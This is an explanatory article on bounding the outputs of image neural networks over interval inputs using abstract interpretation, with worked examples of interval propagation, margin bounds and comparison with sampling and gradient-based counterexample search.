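# Bounding the outputs of image-based neural networks on interval inputs by abstract interpretation

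## What is an interval image?

An interval image gives a range for each pixel value instead of a single number, so it represents every image whose pixel values lie within those ranges. A neural network for images normally takes in one image and returns a few numbers, such as a score for each kind of object it can recognise. For an interval image, engineers can calculate, layer by layer, ranges for the outputs that hold for every image it represents. This calculation is a form of abstract interpretation, a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1970s to prove facts about ordinary programs. The output ranges can be used to prove, for example, that no slight change to a photograph can alter a classifier's answer, or that a vehicle steering by camera will avoid the obstacles in a modelled scene from every starting point in some region.

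### From pixels to boxes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue channel. Each channel has a value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 pictures in ten classes that researchers often use, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 channel values. Listed in a fixed order, these values form a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with n = 3,072. An image like this, with a single value for each channel of each pixel, is called a concrete image.

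An interval image I has an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] in place of each value xᵢ, where the lower limit lᵢ is at most the upper limit uᵢ. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, define it as three matrices of intervals, one matrix per colour, which comes to the same thing. The interval image stands for the set of all concrete images within its limits:

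γ(I) = { x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i }

This set is the concretisation of I, and its shape is usually called a box. The box is a rectangle for two channels, a cuboid for three, and the equivalent shape in 3,072 dimensions for 3,072 channels. A concrete image is the special case in which every interval has zero width.

A box can contain a very large number of images. Suppose each channel of a CIFAR-10 picture may move by up to 8 grey levels either way, a change that is hard to see. Each channel then has 17 possible values (fewer if it starts close to 0 or 255), so the box holds up to 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. Specifying the box takes only 6,144 numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each channel. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) considers a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit in which only the 84 brightest pixels may become brighter. With pixel values stored as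 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. Many authors treat channel values as real numbers, which makes the box infinite. The real-valued box contains all the whole-number images, so any bound that holds for it also holds for them.

Abstraction goes the other way, from a set of images to an interval image. For a non-empty set X, the lower and upper limits of the tightest interval image α(X) in each channel are the smallest and largest values in that channel among the images in X. Gehr and colleagues give an example with two values per input, which we can treat as four two-channel images: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Their tightest interval image runs from 0 to 2 in the first channel and from 1 to 3 in the second. It contains nine whole-number images, five of which are not in the original set.

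The extras appear because a box has separate limits for each channel and cannot record that two channels move together. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls intervals "non-relational" for this reason. For example, the tightest box around a square's diagonal is the whole square. The effect is far bigger in an image. If every channel of a CIFAR-10 picture rises by the same whole number of grey levels, from 0 to 8, there are nine possible pictures. The tightest interval image around them allows nine values in each channel independently, so it contains about 10²⁹³¹ pictures, nearly all of them speckled with noise.

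*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) describes how abstraction and concretisation are related for intervals. Abstracting a set X to its box and then concretising the box may add images but never removes any, so X ⊆ γ(α(X)). Concretising a box and then abstracting the resulting set returns the same box. If one set lies inside another, its box lies inside the other's box. Mathematicians call a pair of maps like this a Galois connection.

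### Altered pictures and camera regions

Most work with interval images concerns robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture should not change the network's answer. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual construction, in which a pixel of brightness r becomes the interval [r − ε, r + ε], where ε is the largest change allowed. The intervals need not be symmetric or equally wide. To model brightening, Gehr and colleagues scale channel values from 0 to 1 and let any value of at least 1 − δ rise as far as 1, while the rest stay fixed. With δ = 0.2, the three values (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) become [0.6, 0.6], [0.85, 1] and [0.9, 1]. Because each pixel brightens independently, the interval image includes many unnatural pictures, but it also includes those where a shadow keeps part of the scene dark, which a uniform brightening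 would miss.

In robustness problems of this kind, the box is exactly the set of images being studied, but a box that covers the images from a moving camera can also contain images the camera could never take. Habeeb and colleagues study a vehicle that drives through a computer-modelled 3D scene with one forward-facing camera, and a network that classifies each camera image as "left", "straight" or "right". The vehicle may be anywhere in some region of space, and they want an interval image that covers every picture the camera could take from there. Such a box is not centred on any one picture, and the interval widths vary greatly from pixel to pixel. In their worked example, a pixel well inside a red triangle is pure red from every position, so its three intervals have zero width. Another pixel near the triangle's edge is red from some positions and shows the white background from others.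 Red is (255, 0, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255), so the tightest intervals for this pixel are [255, 255], [0, 255] and [0, 255]. These intervals allow 65,536 colours, including yellow and magenta, although the pixel is only ever red or white.

So the camera problem involves an approximation before the network runs. If the network gives a dangerous answer for some image in the box, that image may be one that no camera in the scene could take, such as one with a yellow pixel. Habeeb and colleagues also had to adapt a standard rendering algorithm to get the pixel limits, whereas in the robustness problem the limits follow directly from the picture and ε.

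### The network and the question about it

An image network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one vector into the next. An affine layer computes Wx + b. Each of its units multiplies the incoming values by fixed weights (a row of the matrix W), adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. An activation function usually follows, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In an example from Gehr and colleagues, the input is (2, 3, 1). A unit with weights (1, 0, 2) and bias −1 gives 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Another unit in the layer, with weights (1, −1, 0) and bias 0, gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

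Networks for images also use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, the filter, slides across the image. At each position, the layer computes a weighted sum of the patch underneath. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to an edge will respond to it in any part of the picture. A convolution is an affine layer, so it can be written as a matrix. Gehr and colleagues do this for a 2 × 2 filter on a 4 × 4 image, which gives a 3 × 3 result. Their matrix has 9 rows of 16 entries, and each row contains the filter's four weights at shifted places and zeros elsewhere. A method that can carry boxes through affine layers and ReLUs can therefore handle convolutions.

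The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called the logit of that class, and the prediction is the class with the highest logit. Many classifiers then apply a softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it does not change the prediction. Other networks have no classes and output a physical quantity, such as a position in metres.

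Let F be the function that the whole network computes. A concrete image x has one output F(x). An interval image raises a wider question: which outputs are possible? The answer is the set of all F(x) with x in γ(I). Often one only needs to know that this set avoids trouble, and *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the general form of such a property:

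x ∈ X ⟹ F(x) ∈ A

Every input in the set X must have its output in the acceptable set A. For robustness, X is the box and A contains all outputs where the correct class has the highest logit. For a network that outputs a position, A might be an interval of safe positions. Habeeb and colleagues instead need to find the set of possible outputs, since a vehicle may turn either way without error. For each direction, they check whether some image in the box leads to it, and the directions that pass make up the set.

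### Soundness, precision and completeness

Nobody can run a network on 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, so abstract interpretation replaces the true set of outputs with a simpler description, such as one interval per logit. The first requirement is that this description be sound, meaning that it includes every possible output. Similarly, the step from a camera region to an interval image is sound if the box contains every picture the camera could take there. A proof needs every step to be sound, because the network might fail on an image that was left out.

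Soundness alone is easy to achieve, but a useful bound must also be precise, that is, close to the true range. An output interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is sound for any network, and an interval image with [0, 255] in every channel is sound for any scene, but both are too wide to be useful. The four two-channel images from earlier show how imprecision can prevent a proof. Suppose a network layer computes 2x₁ − x₂ as its first output, and the property to prove is that this output never falls below −2. The property holds for the four images, whose outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 2. But the box around them also contains (0, 3), for which the output is −3, so a calculation that starts from the box cannot prove the property.

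When a sound method's output bounds lie inside the acceptable set, the property therefore holds for every image in the box. When they do not, either the box contains a counterexample, an image whose output violates the property, or the bounds are too loose. Patrick Cousot's overview *Abstract Interpretation* uses the term "false alarms" for the second case.

A method is complete if, given enough time, it always proves a true property or finds a counterexample to a false one. No such method can exist for computer programs in general, because the problem is undecidable. Networks built from affine layers and ReLUs are easier, because they perform a fixed number of operations and each ReLU has just two cases, so an algorithm can in principle check every combination. However, there can be a great many combinations, and Albarghouthi notes that the verification problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm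 is likely to solve all instances quickly. Approximating the output range is also hard. Wang and colleagues consider networks whose single output lies between 0 and 1. They prove, on a common assumption in complexity theory, that finding the output range to within any tolerance smaller than one half is harder than the NP-complete problems. With a tolerance of one half or more, the task is trivial.

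Albarghouthi's textbook calls methods that hand the network to a constraint solver "complete" and those based on abstraction "approximate", but in practice the two overlap. Habeeb and colleagues use alpha-beta-CROWN, a complete verifier that calculates bounds and then splits the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose. It is complete only for the box it receives, which may contain pictures that the camera could never take, so their algorithm still has to check whether each apparent collision is real.

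### Where the method comes from

The mathematician Ramon Moore conceived interval analysis, a way of calculating with ranges, in 1958, according to the memorial article *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016). His 1966 book *Interval Analysis* was the first systematic treatment. He wanted computers to give guaranteed limits on the error of a calculation along with its result. Others had reached similar rules before him or at about the same time; Reliable Computing's *Early Papers on Interval Computations* lists R. C. Young, P. S. Dwyer, M. Warmus and T. Sunaga. Two colleagues recall in the memorial that Moore readily told people that interval arithmetic gave bounds that were far too wide when he used it to solve systems of linear equations by elimination. Interval bounds on neural networks have the same problem.

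In *Abstract interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot (1977) gave the general theory of running a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as intervals, so that the result covers everything the program could do. An analyser built this way can track a range for each variable and prove, for example, that a program never reads past the end of an array.

Thrun used interval arithmetic to check neural networks in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* in 1994, well before the several 2018 papers to which Albarghouthi dates this use. He attached an interval to every unit of a trained network and tightened the intervals forwards and backwards through the layers. This let him prove rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C". He tried the method on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, where the classes were safe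 positions and positions in which the arm would hit the table. On average, eleven proved rules covered more than half of all joint settings. Coverage then grew more slowly near the boundary between the classes, and 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%.

Pulina and Tacchella introduced abstract interpretation proper in 2010, also with a robot arm. Their network took six joint angles and used three hidden units to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis. All the training positions lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the network's typical error on positions held back from training was about 2 centimetres. Their tool found joint angles that pushed the output beyond 0.55 metres, although the training range and typical error suggested it would stay close to 0.35 metres. The tightest limit the tool could prove was 0.575 metres.

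Three hidden units are very few, and neither study dealt with images. In 2018, Gehr and colleagues extended the approach to images with AI2, which they present as the first sound analyser able to handle convolutional networks. It proved robustness properties of image classifiers with up to 53,000 units, using boxes and zonotopes, which are more flexible shapes that can record how values vary together.

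## How do intervals pass through a network to its outputs?

Finding the exact range of a network's output over a box of inputs means solving two optimisation problems, one for the smallest value and one for the largest. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) describes the task this way for engineering models in general. An output may rise and fall many times as the inputs change, so there is usually no formula for either extreme, and a numerical search has to cover as many dimensions as there are inputs, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

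Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids the search by working through the network one layer at a time, because the extremes of a single operation are easy to find even when those of the whole network are not. It calculates an interval for every unit of the first layer, uses those intervals as the input box of the second layer, and so on to the outputs. The final intervals are usually wider than the true ranges because each step discards information about how the units vary together.

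### Affine and convolutional layers

An abstract transformer is a rule that carries intervals, or some other description of a set, through one operation. According to *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), such a rule is sound if applying the operation to any values from the incoming intervals gives a result in the outgoing interval.

Addition has the simplest rule:

[l, u] + [l′, u′] = [l + l′, u + u′]

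Albarghouthi proves the rule for adding intervals by adding two inequalities. If l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′, then l + l′ ≤ x + y ≤ u + u′. Multiplying an interval by a weight multiplies both limits, and a negative weight also swaps them because the largest input gives the smallest result.

An affine layer Wx + b uses only these operations. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with every negative entry replaced by zero, and W⁻ the matrix W with every positive entry replaced by zero, so that W = W⁺ + W⁻. If the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

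l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

A unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [1, 2], has a lower limit of 2 × 0 − 3 × 2 + 1 = −5 and an upper limit of 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 1 = 0. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) stress in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* that positive and negative weights must be treated separately. Running the layer once on the lower limits of the inputs and once on the upper limits would give −2 and −3 here, so the "lower" limit would be above the "upper" one.

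The same rule has a second form that is often more convenient. Describe each interval by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2, so that l = c − r and u = c + r. Substituting these into the formula for l′ gives

l′ = (W⁺ + W⁻)c − (W⁺ − W⁻)r + b = Wc + b − |W|r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The upper limit works out as Wc + b + |W|r in the same way. The new centre is therefore Wc + b, the ordinary output of the layer for the centre of the box, and the new radius is |W|r. In the example, the centres are 0.5 and 1.5 and both radii are 0.5. The new centre is 1 − 4.5 + 1 = −2.5 and the new radius is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which gives [−5, 0] again.

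The second form also shows that the output widths are |W| times the input widths, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. The bias does not affect the widths, and a negative weight widens the result as much as a positive weight of the same size. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the radius of a first-layer unit is ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, regardless of the image.

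These limits are exact for a single unit, given the incoming box. The unit reaches its lower limit when every input with a positive weight is as low as possible and every input with a negative weight is as high as possible. Another unit may reach its limit at a different corner of the box, so the layer's output box can contain combinations of values that no input produces.

The same rule covers convolutional layers. The new centres come from convolving the image of centres with the filter and adding the bias, and the new radii come from convolving the image of radii with the absolute values of the filter's weights. Consider a 2 × 2 filter that detects vertical edges, with weights of −1 in the left column and 1 in the right. On an evenly grey patch its output is 0. If each pixel may change by up to 8 grey levels in either direction, the output radius is 4 × 8 = 32, so the interval is [−32,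 32]. The output reaches 32 when the two left pixels fall by 8 and the two right pixels rise by 8. The calculation is the same for a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image, which has 27 weights for each output.

### Activation functions and pooling

ReLU never falls as its input rises. For any function with this property, the lowest input gives the lowest output and the highest input gives the highest, so the rule is

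f([l, u]) = [f(l), f(u)]

This covers the sigmoid and tanh functions too. ReLU has three cases. If the input interval is [3, 5], the unit passes it on unchanged. If it is [−5, −3], the output is 0 for every image in the box. If it is [−1, 2], the output interval is [0, 2], and the unit is an unstable ReLU, meaning it returns 0 for some values in the interval and passes others through. Its output interval is exact, but on its own it no longer shows which inputs led to which outputs.

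The rule fails for functions that fall and then rise. GELU, an activation function common in newer networks, dips to about −0.17 near an input of −0.75. Its values at −3 and 0 are both within 0.005 of zero, so an output interval computed from those two endpoints would leave out the dip and be unsound. A correct rule must also check for a minimum inside the input interval.

Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small patch with one number, either the largest value in the patch (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling). Neither number can fall when a value in the patch rises. *SHIELD* (2025), a method for training networks on a series of tasks, therefore applies each operation once to the lower limits and once to the upper limits. For a patch with the intervals [0.2, 0.5], [0.4, 0.45], [0, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.3], max pooling gives [0.4, 0.9] and average pooling gives the narrower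 interval [0.175, 0.5375].

*SHIELD* prefers average pooling because its bounds are often tighter, but which kind of pooling gives tighter bounds depends on the patch. The width after average pooling is the mean of the input widths, while the width after max pooling can be anywhere from zero to the largest input width. If one pixel is certainly the brightest and has a narrow interval, the max-pooled interval is just as narrow, however uncertain the other pixels are.

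### Batch normalisation and residual connections

Batch normalisation rescales the values in a network to keep them in a convenient range. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of pictures. Once the network is in use, as Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) explain in *CNN-Cert*, it scales and shifts by fixed numbers:

y = g(x − m)/√(v + e) + h

Here m and v are running averages of the mean and variance from training, g and h are learned, and e is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The operation is affine with one weight per unit, so the rule for affine layers applies, including swapping the bounds when g is negative. With g = −2, m = 1, √(v + e) = 0.5 and h = 0, the input interval [1, 2] becomes [−4, 0].

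Methods differ in how they compute batch normalization statistics during training. *SHIELD* computes the mean and variance over all the lower and upper bounds together, whereas Shi and colleagues compute the scale and shift from unperturbed images. A bound on a trained network must use the constants stored in that network, because different constants would define a different function.

Many image networks also have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past one or more layers and add it to their output. In the block that Boopathy and colleagues describe, the output is

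y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ + x

with convolutions for W₁ and W₂. To bound y, one carries the intervals for x through the two convolutions and the ReLU, then adds the original intervals for x by the addition rule. Both terms depend on the same x, but the addition rule is sound for every pair of values from the two intervals, so it is also sound for the pairs that can actually occur.

Some networks multiply two values that both depend on the image, as happens in the attention layers of transformers. Swapping the limits based on the sign of one weight is not enough here, so Albarghouthi multiplies each limit of one interval by each limit of the other and takes the smallest and largest of the four products. For [−1, 1] times [−3, −2], the products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the result is [−3, 3].

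### Why the final intervals are sound

Each of these rules is sound for one operation, so soundness for the whole network follows by induction. George and colleagues use the same argument.

Because the network has no loops, its operations can be listed in an order v₁, v₂, …, v_N in which each comes after all those whose results it uses. This ordering also works with residual connections, which skip over layers. We claim that for every concrete image x in the box and every k, the value that vₖ produces for x lies in the interval calculated for vₖ.

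The claim holds for the input pixels, because x is in the box. Suppose it holds for every operation before vₖ. Then the values that go into vₖ lie in their intervals, and since the rule for vₖ is sound, the value that comes out lies in the interval for vₖ. Working along the list in this way, one reaches the outputs after a finite number of steps. The image x could have been any image in the box, so the output intervals hold for all of them. ∎

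The argument holds for any weights, any number of layers and any training method. A new kind of layer requires a proof of only one new rule. But a single unsound rule can invalidate every interval calculated after it. George and colleagues guard against this by writing the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their bound calculation uses the same definition of the network as the program that runs the network. The proof above assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results.

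The proof does not establish how wide the intervals are. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that when the lower and upper input limits coincide, so do the output limits. For a concrete image, where every interval has zero width, the interval calculation is the same as the ordinary one.

### What the calculation costs

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Most of that computation is multiplication by weight matrices. The centre-and-radius form needs two such products per layer (Wc and |W|r), while the sign-split form needs four (W⁺l, W⁻u, W⁺u and W⁻l). For a fully connected layer with 3,072 inputs and 512 units, each product takes about 1.6 million multiplications, so the centre-and-radius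 form saves about 3.1 million.

Activation functions are easier to apply to an interval's lower and upper limits than to its centre and radius, because the centre of the output interval is generally not the function's value at the centre of the input interval. Gowal and colleagues therefore switch between the two forms at each layer, which takes only a few additions and halvings per unit.

Solving the two optimisation problems directly would take far more computation. Faza and colleagues put the number of network runs at twice the number of outputs times the number of search steps, so ten logits and 100 steps per search would require 2,000 runs for a single interval image. IBP needs little enough computation that Gowal and colleagues repeat it at every step of training.

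### A two-pixel network

A network with two pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Each pixel, x₁ and x₂, has a brightness in [0.4, 0.6], so the box is a square centred on the concrete image (0.5, 0.5). The first layer computes the sum and the difference of the pixels:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

ReLUs turn these into a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂). The last layer computes the logits of two classes, A and B:

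A = 2a₁ − a₂ and B = a₁ + 2a₂ + 0.3

| Quantity | Value for the image (0.5, 0.5) | Interval for the whole box |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | [0.4, 0.6] each |
| z₁ | 1 | [0.8, 1.2] |
| z₂ | 0 | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| a₁ | 1 | [0.8, 1.2] |
| a₂ | 0 | [0, 0.2] |
| A | 2 | [1.4, 2.4] |
| B | 1.3 | [1.1, 1.9] |

The lower limit of z₂ comes from the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The first ReLU's input is always positive, so its interval stays the same. The second ReLU is unstable, so its interval shrinks to [0, 0.2]. The weight of a₂ in A is negative, so the lower limit of A is 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 and the upper limit is 2 × 1.2 − 0 = 2.4. Both weights in B are positive, so its limits are 0.8 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.1 and 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.9.

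The network chooses A at the centre of the box, but the logit intervals do not prove that it chooses A everywhere in the box, because they overlap between 1.4 and 1.9. The intervals do not rule out an image with a logit of 1.5 for A and 1.8 for B, for which the network would choose B.

Tighter intervals for the logits would not show whether A is always larger than B, because their true ranges, [1.6, 2.4] for A and [1.1, 1.7] for B, overlap. But A is lowest at the image (0.4, 0.4), where B is 1.1, and B is highest at the image (0.6, 0.4), where A is 1.8. To find out whether A is always larger, one has to compare the two logits for the same image.

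### Bounding the margin

The margin of class A over class B is the logit of A minus the logit of B. If its lower bound is positive, A scores higher than B for every image in the box. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) states robustness in terms of the smallest margin of the correct class over any other class, for any image in the box. The network is robust if this margin is positive.

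One way to bound the margin is to subtract the logit intervals. The lowest A minus the highest B is 1.4 − 1.9 = −0.5, and the highest A minus the lowest B is 2.4 − 1.1 = 1.3. The resulting interval, [−0.5, 1.3], allows for the impossible case where A is at its lowest and B at its highest for the same image.

Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the subtraction into the last layer. The logits are affine functions of a₁ and a₂, so their difference is too:

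A − B = (2a₁ − a₂) − (a₁ + 2a₂ + 0.3) = a₁ − 3a₂ − 0.3

The affine rule gives this expression a lower limit of 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1 and an upper limit of 1.2 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.9.

Merging never loosens the bound. Both methods give an interval with the same centre, here 0.4, but the radius can differ. If we subtract the logit intervals, a unit with weight p in one logit and q in the other adds (|p| + |q|) times its radius to the radius of the margin. After merging, it adds |p − q| times its radius, which is never more. The unit a₁ has weights 2 and 1, so its factor drops from 3 to 1. The unit a₂ has weights −1 and 2, so its factor stays at 3 because the signs are opposite. Merging therefore helps most when each unit's weights in the two logits have the same sign.

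The true range of the margin is [0.1, 0.9]. When x₁ is at most x₂, a₂ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.5. When x₁ is larger than x₂, the margin is −2x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.3, which is lowest at the image (0.6, 0.4), where it is −1.2 + 1.6 − 0.3 = 0.1. So A wins for every image in the box, but even the merged bound of −0.1 is slightly too low to prove it.

How much this matters depends on the size of the box. If each pixel may differ from 0.5 by up to ε, where ε is at most 0.5, the same calculations give the following lower limits.

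| Method | Lower limit of A − B | Positive when ε is below |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the logit intervals | 0.7 − 12ε | 0.058 |
| Merge the subtraction into the last layer | 0.7 − 8ε | 0.088 |
| Exact minimum | 0.7 − 6ε | 0.117 |

All three methods give A a lead of 0.7 when ε is zero, but the lower limit on that lead falls at different rates as the box grows. Merging extends the provable range by half and adds almost no computation.

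A classifier with ten classes needs nine margins, one for each incorrect class. Each margin has its own merged row of weights, the correct class's row minus the incorrect class's row. An image is proved robust when all nine lower bounds are positive. George and colleagues check margins like these for a classifier with a single affine layer that recognises handwritten digits in 8-by-8-pixel images. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly. With ε = 0.02, their program proved 318 of the 360 robust, a certified accuracy of 88%.

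Margins also give the best way to bound a softmax output. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, write the probability of class j in terms of logit differences:

pⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(xₖ − xⱼ))

where the sum runs over all the other classes k. The probability falls as any of these differences rises, so the upper limits of the differences give its lower limit, and the lower limits give its upper limit. In the two-pixel network, the merged margin puts B − A in [−0.9, 0.1] and the probability of A between 0.475 and 0.711. The true range is 0.525 to 0.711.

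The more familiar formula for softmax divides exp(A) by exp(A) + exp(B). Applying interval rules separately to the numerator and denominator gives an upper bound of exp(2.4) / (exp(1.4) + exp(1.1)), or about 1.56. This bound is sound but useless, since no probability exceeds 1. A proof about the predicted class needs only bounds on the logits. Softmax bounds matter when the property concerns the probabilities themselves, or when softmax appears inside the network, as in transformers.

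### Reading the result as a set of classes

The bounds give a list of classes that the network might choose for images in the box. A class comes off the list if the lower bound on another class's margin over it is positive. Because the bounds are sound, every class that the network chooses for some image in the box stays on the list. If only one class remains, the network provably chooses it for every image in the box.

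Suppose a network that steers a vehicle has the logit intervals [2, 3] for "left", [2.5, 4] for "straight" and [0, 1.9] for "right". The highest value for "right" is below the lowest value for "left", so no image in the box can make the vehicle turn right. The intervals for "left" and "straight" overlap, so the bounds rule out neither. If the only obstacle is on the right, this may be enough for a safety proof, even though the prediction is undecided.

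The list includes every class that the bounds fail to rule out, even if no image leads to it. In the two-pixel network, both classes remain on the list because the merged margin interval [−0.1, 0.9] includes negative and positive values, but the network never chooses B. Le and colleagues call the verifier's answer in such a case "unknown".

If the constant in B is 0.45 instead of 0.3, the merged margin interval becomes [−0.25, 0.75], which again proves nothing. This time there is a counterexample, the image (0.6, 0.4), where A is 1.8 and B is 1.85, so the network chooses B. The lower bound is negative in both versions, so we can't tell from it alone whether a wrong output exists or which image to try. Intervals can prove a failure only when the upper bound of the margin is negative, because then B wins for every image in the box.

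George and colleagues tested several methods on 30 properties of networks that classify handwritten digits. IBP proved none of them, while α-CROWN, which computes tighter bounds, proved 13. The network was therefore safe for at least those 13, and IBP's result was "unknown" only because its bounds were too loose.

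## How does this differ from testing sampled images?

When interval bounds don't answer a question, a tester can instead pick images from the box, run the network on each one and check the outputs. This takes one ordinary run per image and requires no knowledge of the network's layers. But finding no wrong answers in the sample doesn't prove that the network is right on every image in the box.

### Inner and outer bounds

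Suppose a tester runs the network on some images from the box and records the lowest and highest values of one output. Each recorded value really occurs, so the recorded range lies inside the true range. The true range in turn lies inside any sound bounds:

lower bound ≤ true minimum ≤ lowest sampled value

highest sampled value ≤ true maximum ≤ upper bound

The sampled values are therefore an inner bound on the true range, and abstract interpretation gives an outer bound.

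Sampling can disprove the claim that class A scores higher than class B for every image in the box, because one image with a negative margin is a counterexample. Anyone can check it by running the network on that image. But a million images with positive margins don't prove the claim, because the box may hold 10³⁷⁸⁰ others. An outer bound can prove the claim, though it usually can't disprove it.

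Sampling gives an upper bound on the lowest margin, and abstract interpretation gives a lower bound. In the two-pixel network, the merged interval calculation showed that the margin never falls below −0.1. The image (0.55, 0.45) has a margin of 0.4, so the lowest margin is between −0.1 and 0.4. Testing more samples can reduce the upper bound, and a better bounding method can raise the lower one. Once both bounds have the same sign, we know whether the margin is positive for every image in the input range.

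The same reasoning applies to the set of classes that a network might choose, since any class it chooses for a sampled image belongs to that set. The bounds for the steering network excluded "right", so one sampled image that leads to "left" and one that leads to "straight" would determine the set exactly.

### Random samples and corners

Random sampling rarely gets close to an extreme value. The lowest margin in the two-pixel network is 0.1, at the image (0.6, 0.4). If x₁ is s below 0.6 and x₂ is t above 0.4, the margin near this corner is 0.1 + 2s + 4t, which is within 0.02 of the minimum when 2s + 4t ≤ 0.02. The images that meet this condition form a right triangle with legs of 0.01 and 0.005 and an area of 0.000025. The box has an area of 0.04, so a uniform random image lands in the triangle with probability 0.000625, or once in 1,600 draws on average. A tester needs about 4,800 draws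 for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

The odds get much worse as pixels are added. If the margin rises from its lowest corner with slope gᵢ in pixel i, and that pixel's interval has width wᵢ, the probability of landing within a small distance d of the minimum is

dⁿ / (n! × g₁w₁ × … × gₙwₙ)

If an output depends linearly on ten pixels, each with a slope of 2 and an interval of width 0.2, sampling the pixels independently and uniformly has about a 3 × 10⁻²⁰ probability of producing an output within 0.02 of the maximum.

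If a unit adds up all 3,072 channel values of a CIFAR-10 image with weights of 1 or −1, and each value can change by up to ε, the output can change by up to 3,072ε in either direction. When the changes are sampled independently and uniformly, most of them cancel out, and the standard deviation of the output is ε√(3,072/3) = 32ε. The largest change among a million sampled images would be around 156ε, about 5% of the maximum. The interval rule for an affine layer gives exactly 3,072ε in one step.

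In both examples the extremes lie at corners of the box, where every pixel is at one of its two limits. Testing only the corners gives the exact range for the two-pixel network, whose four corners have margins of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. But a CIFAR-10 box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, or about 10⁹²⁵, which is too many to test.

Testing every corner of the input box can still miss the largest or smallest output, because it may occur inside the box. For example, a network with two ReLUs can compute −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals −|x|. On the interval [−1, 1], the output is −1 at both ends and rises to 0 in the middle. Both ends satisfy the property that the output stays below −0.5, but half of the interval violates it. IBP gives [0, 1] for each ReLU and [−2, 0] for the output. The lower bound is looser than necessary, but the output interval includes the maximum of 0.

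### Guided search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a counterexample by following the slope of the margin. The gradient of the margin has one entry per channel, which gives the rate at which the margin rises as that channel's value rises. The software used to train networks can compute all the entries at once. PGD starts from a random image in the box and moves every channel by a fixed step a in the direction that lowers the margin. Any channel that has left its interval then goes back to the nearest limit, which is the "projection" in the name. The search repeats the update

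x ← clip(x − a × sign(∇m(x)), l, u)

where m is the margin, ∇m is its gradient, and l and u are the limits of the box.

In the two-pixel network, a search starts from (0.52, 0.48), where the margin is 0.58 and its gradient is (−2, 4). With a step of 0.05, the search raises x₁ and lowers x₂ to reach (0.57, 0.43), where the margin is 0.28. The second step would reach (0.62, 0.38), but the projection moves this point to (0.6, 0.4), where the margin is at its exact minimum of 0.1.

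From (0.45, 0.55), the same search fails. The gradient there is (1, 1), so both pixels get darker until they reach (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is 0.5. The input of the second ReLU is now exactly zero, and software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero. The gradient is therefore still (1, 1), and the search stays there even though a slightly higher x₁ would lower the margin. Every start with x₁ below x₂, which is half of the box, ends at this point. Testers therefore run PGD from many random starts. Here, the probability that ten random starts all fail is 1 in 1,024.

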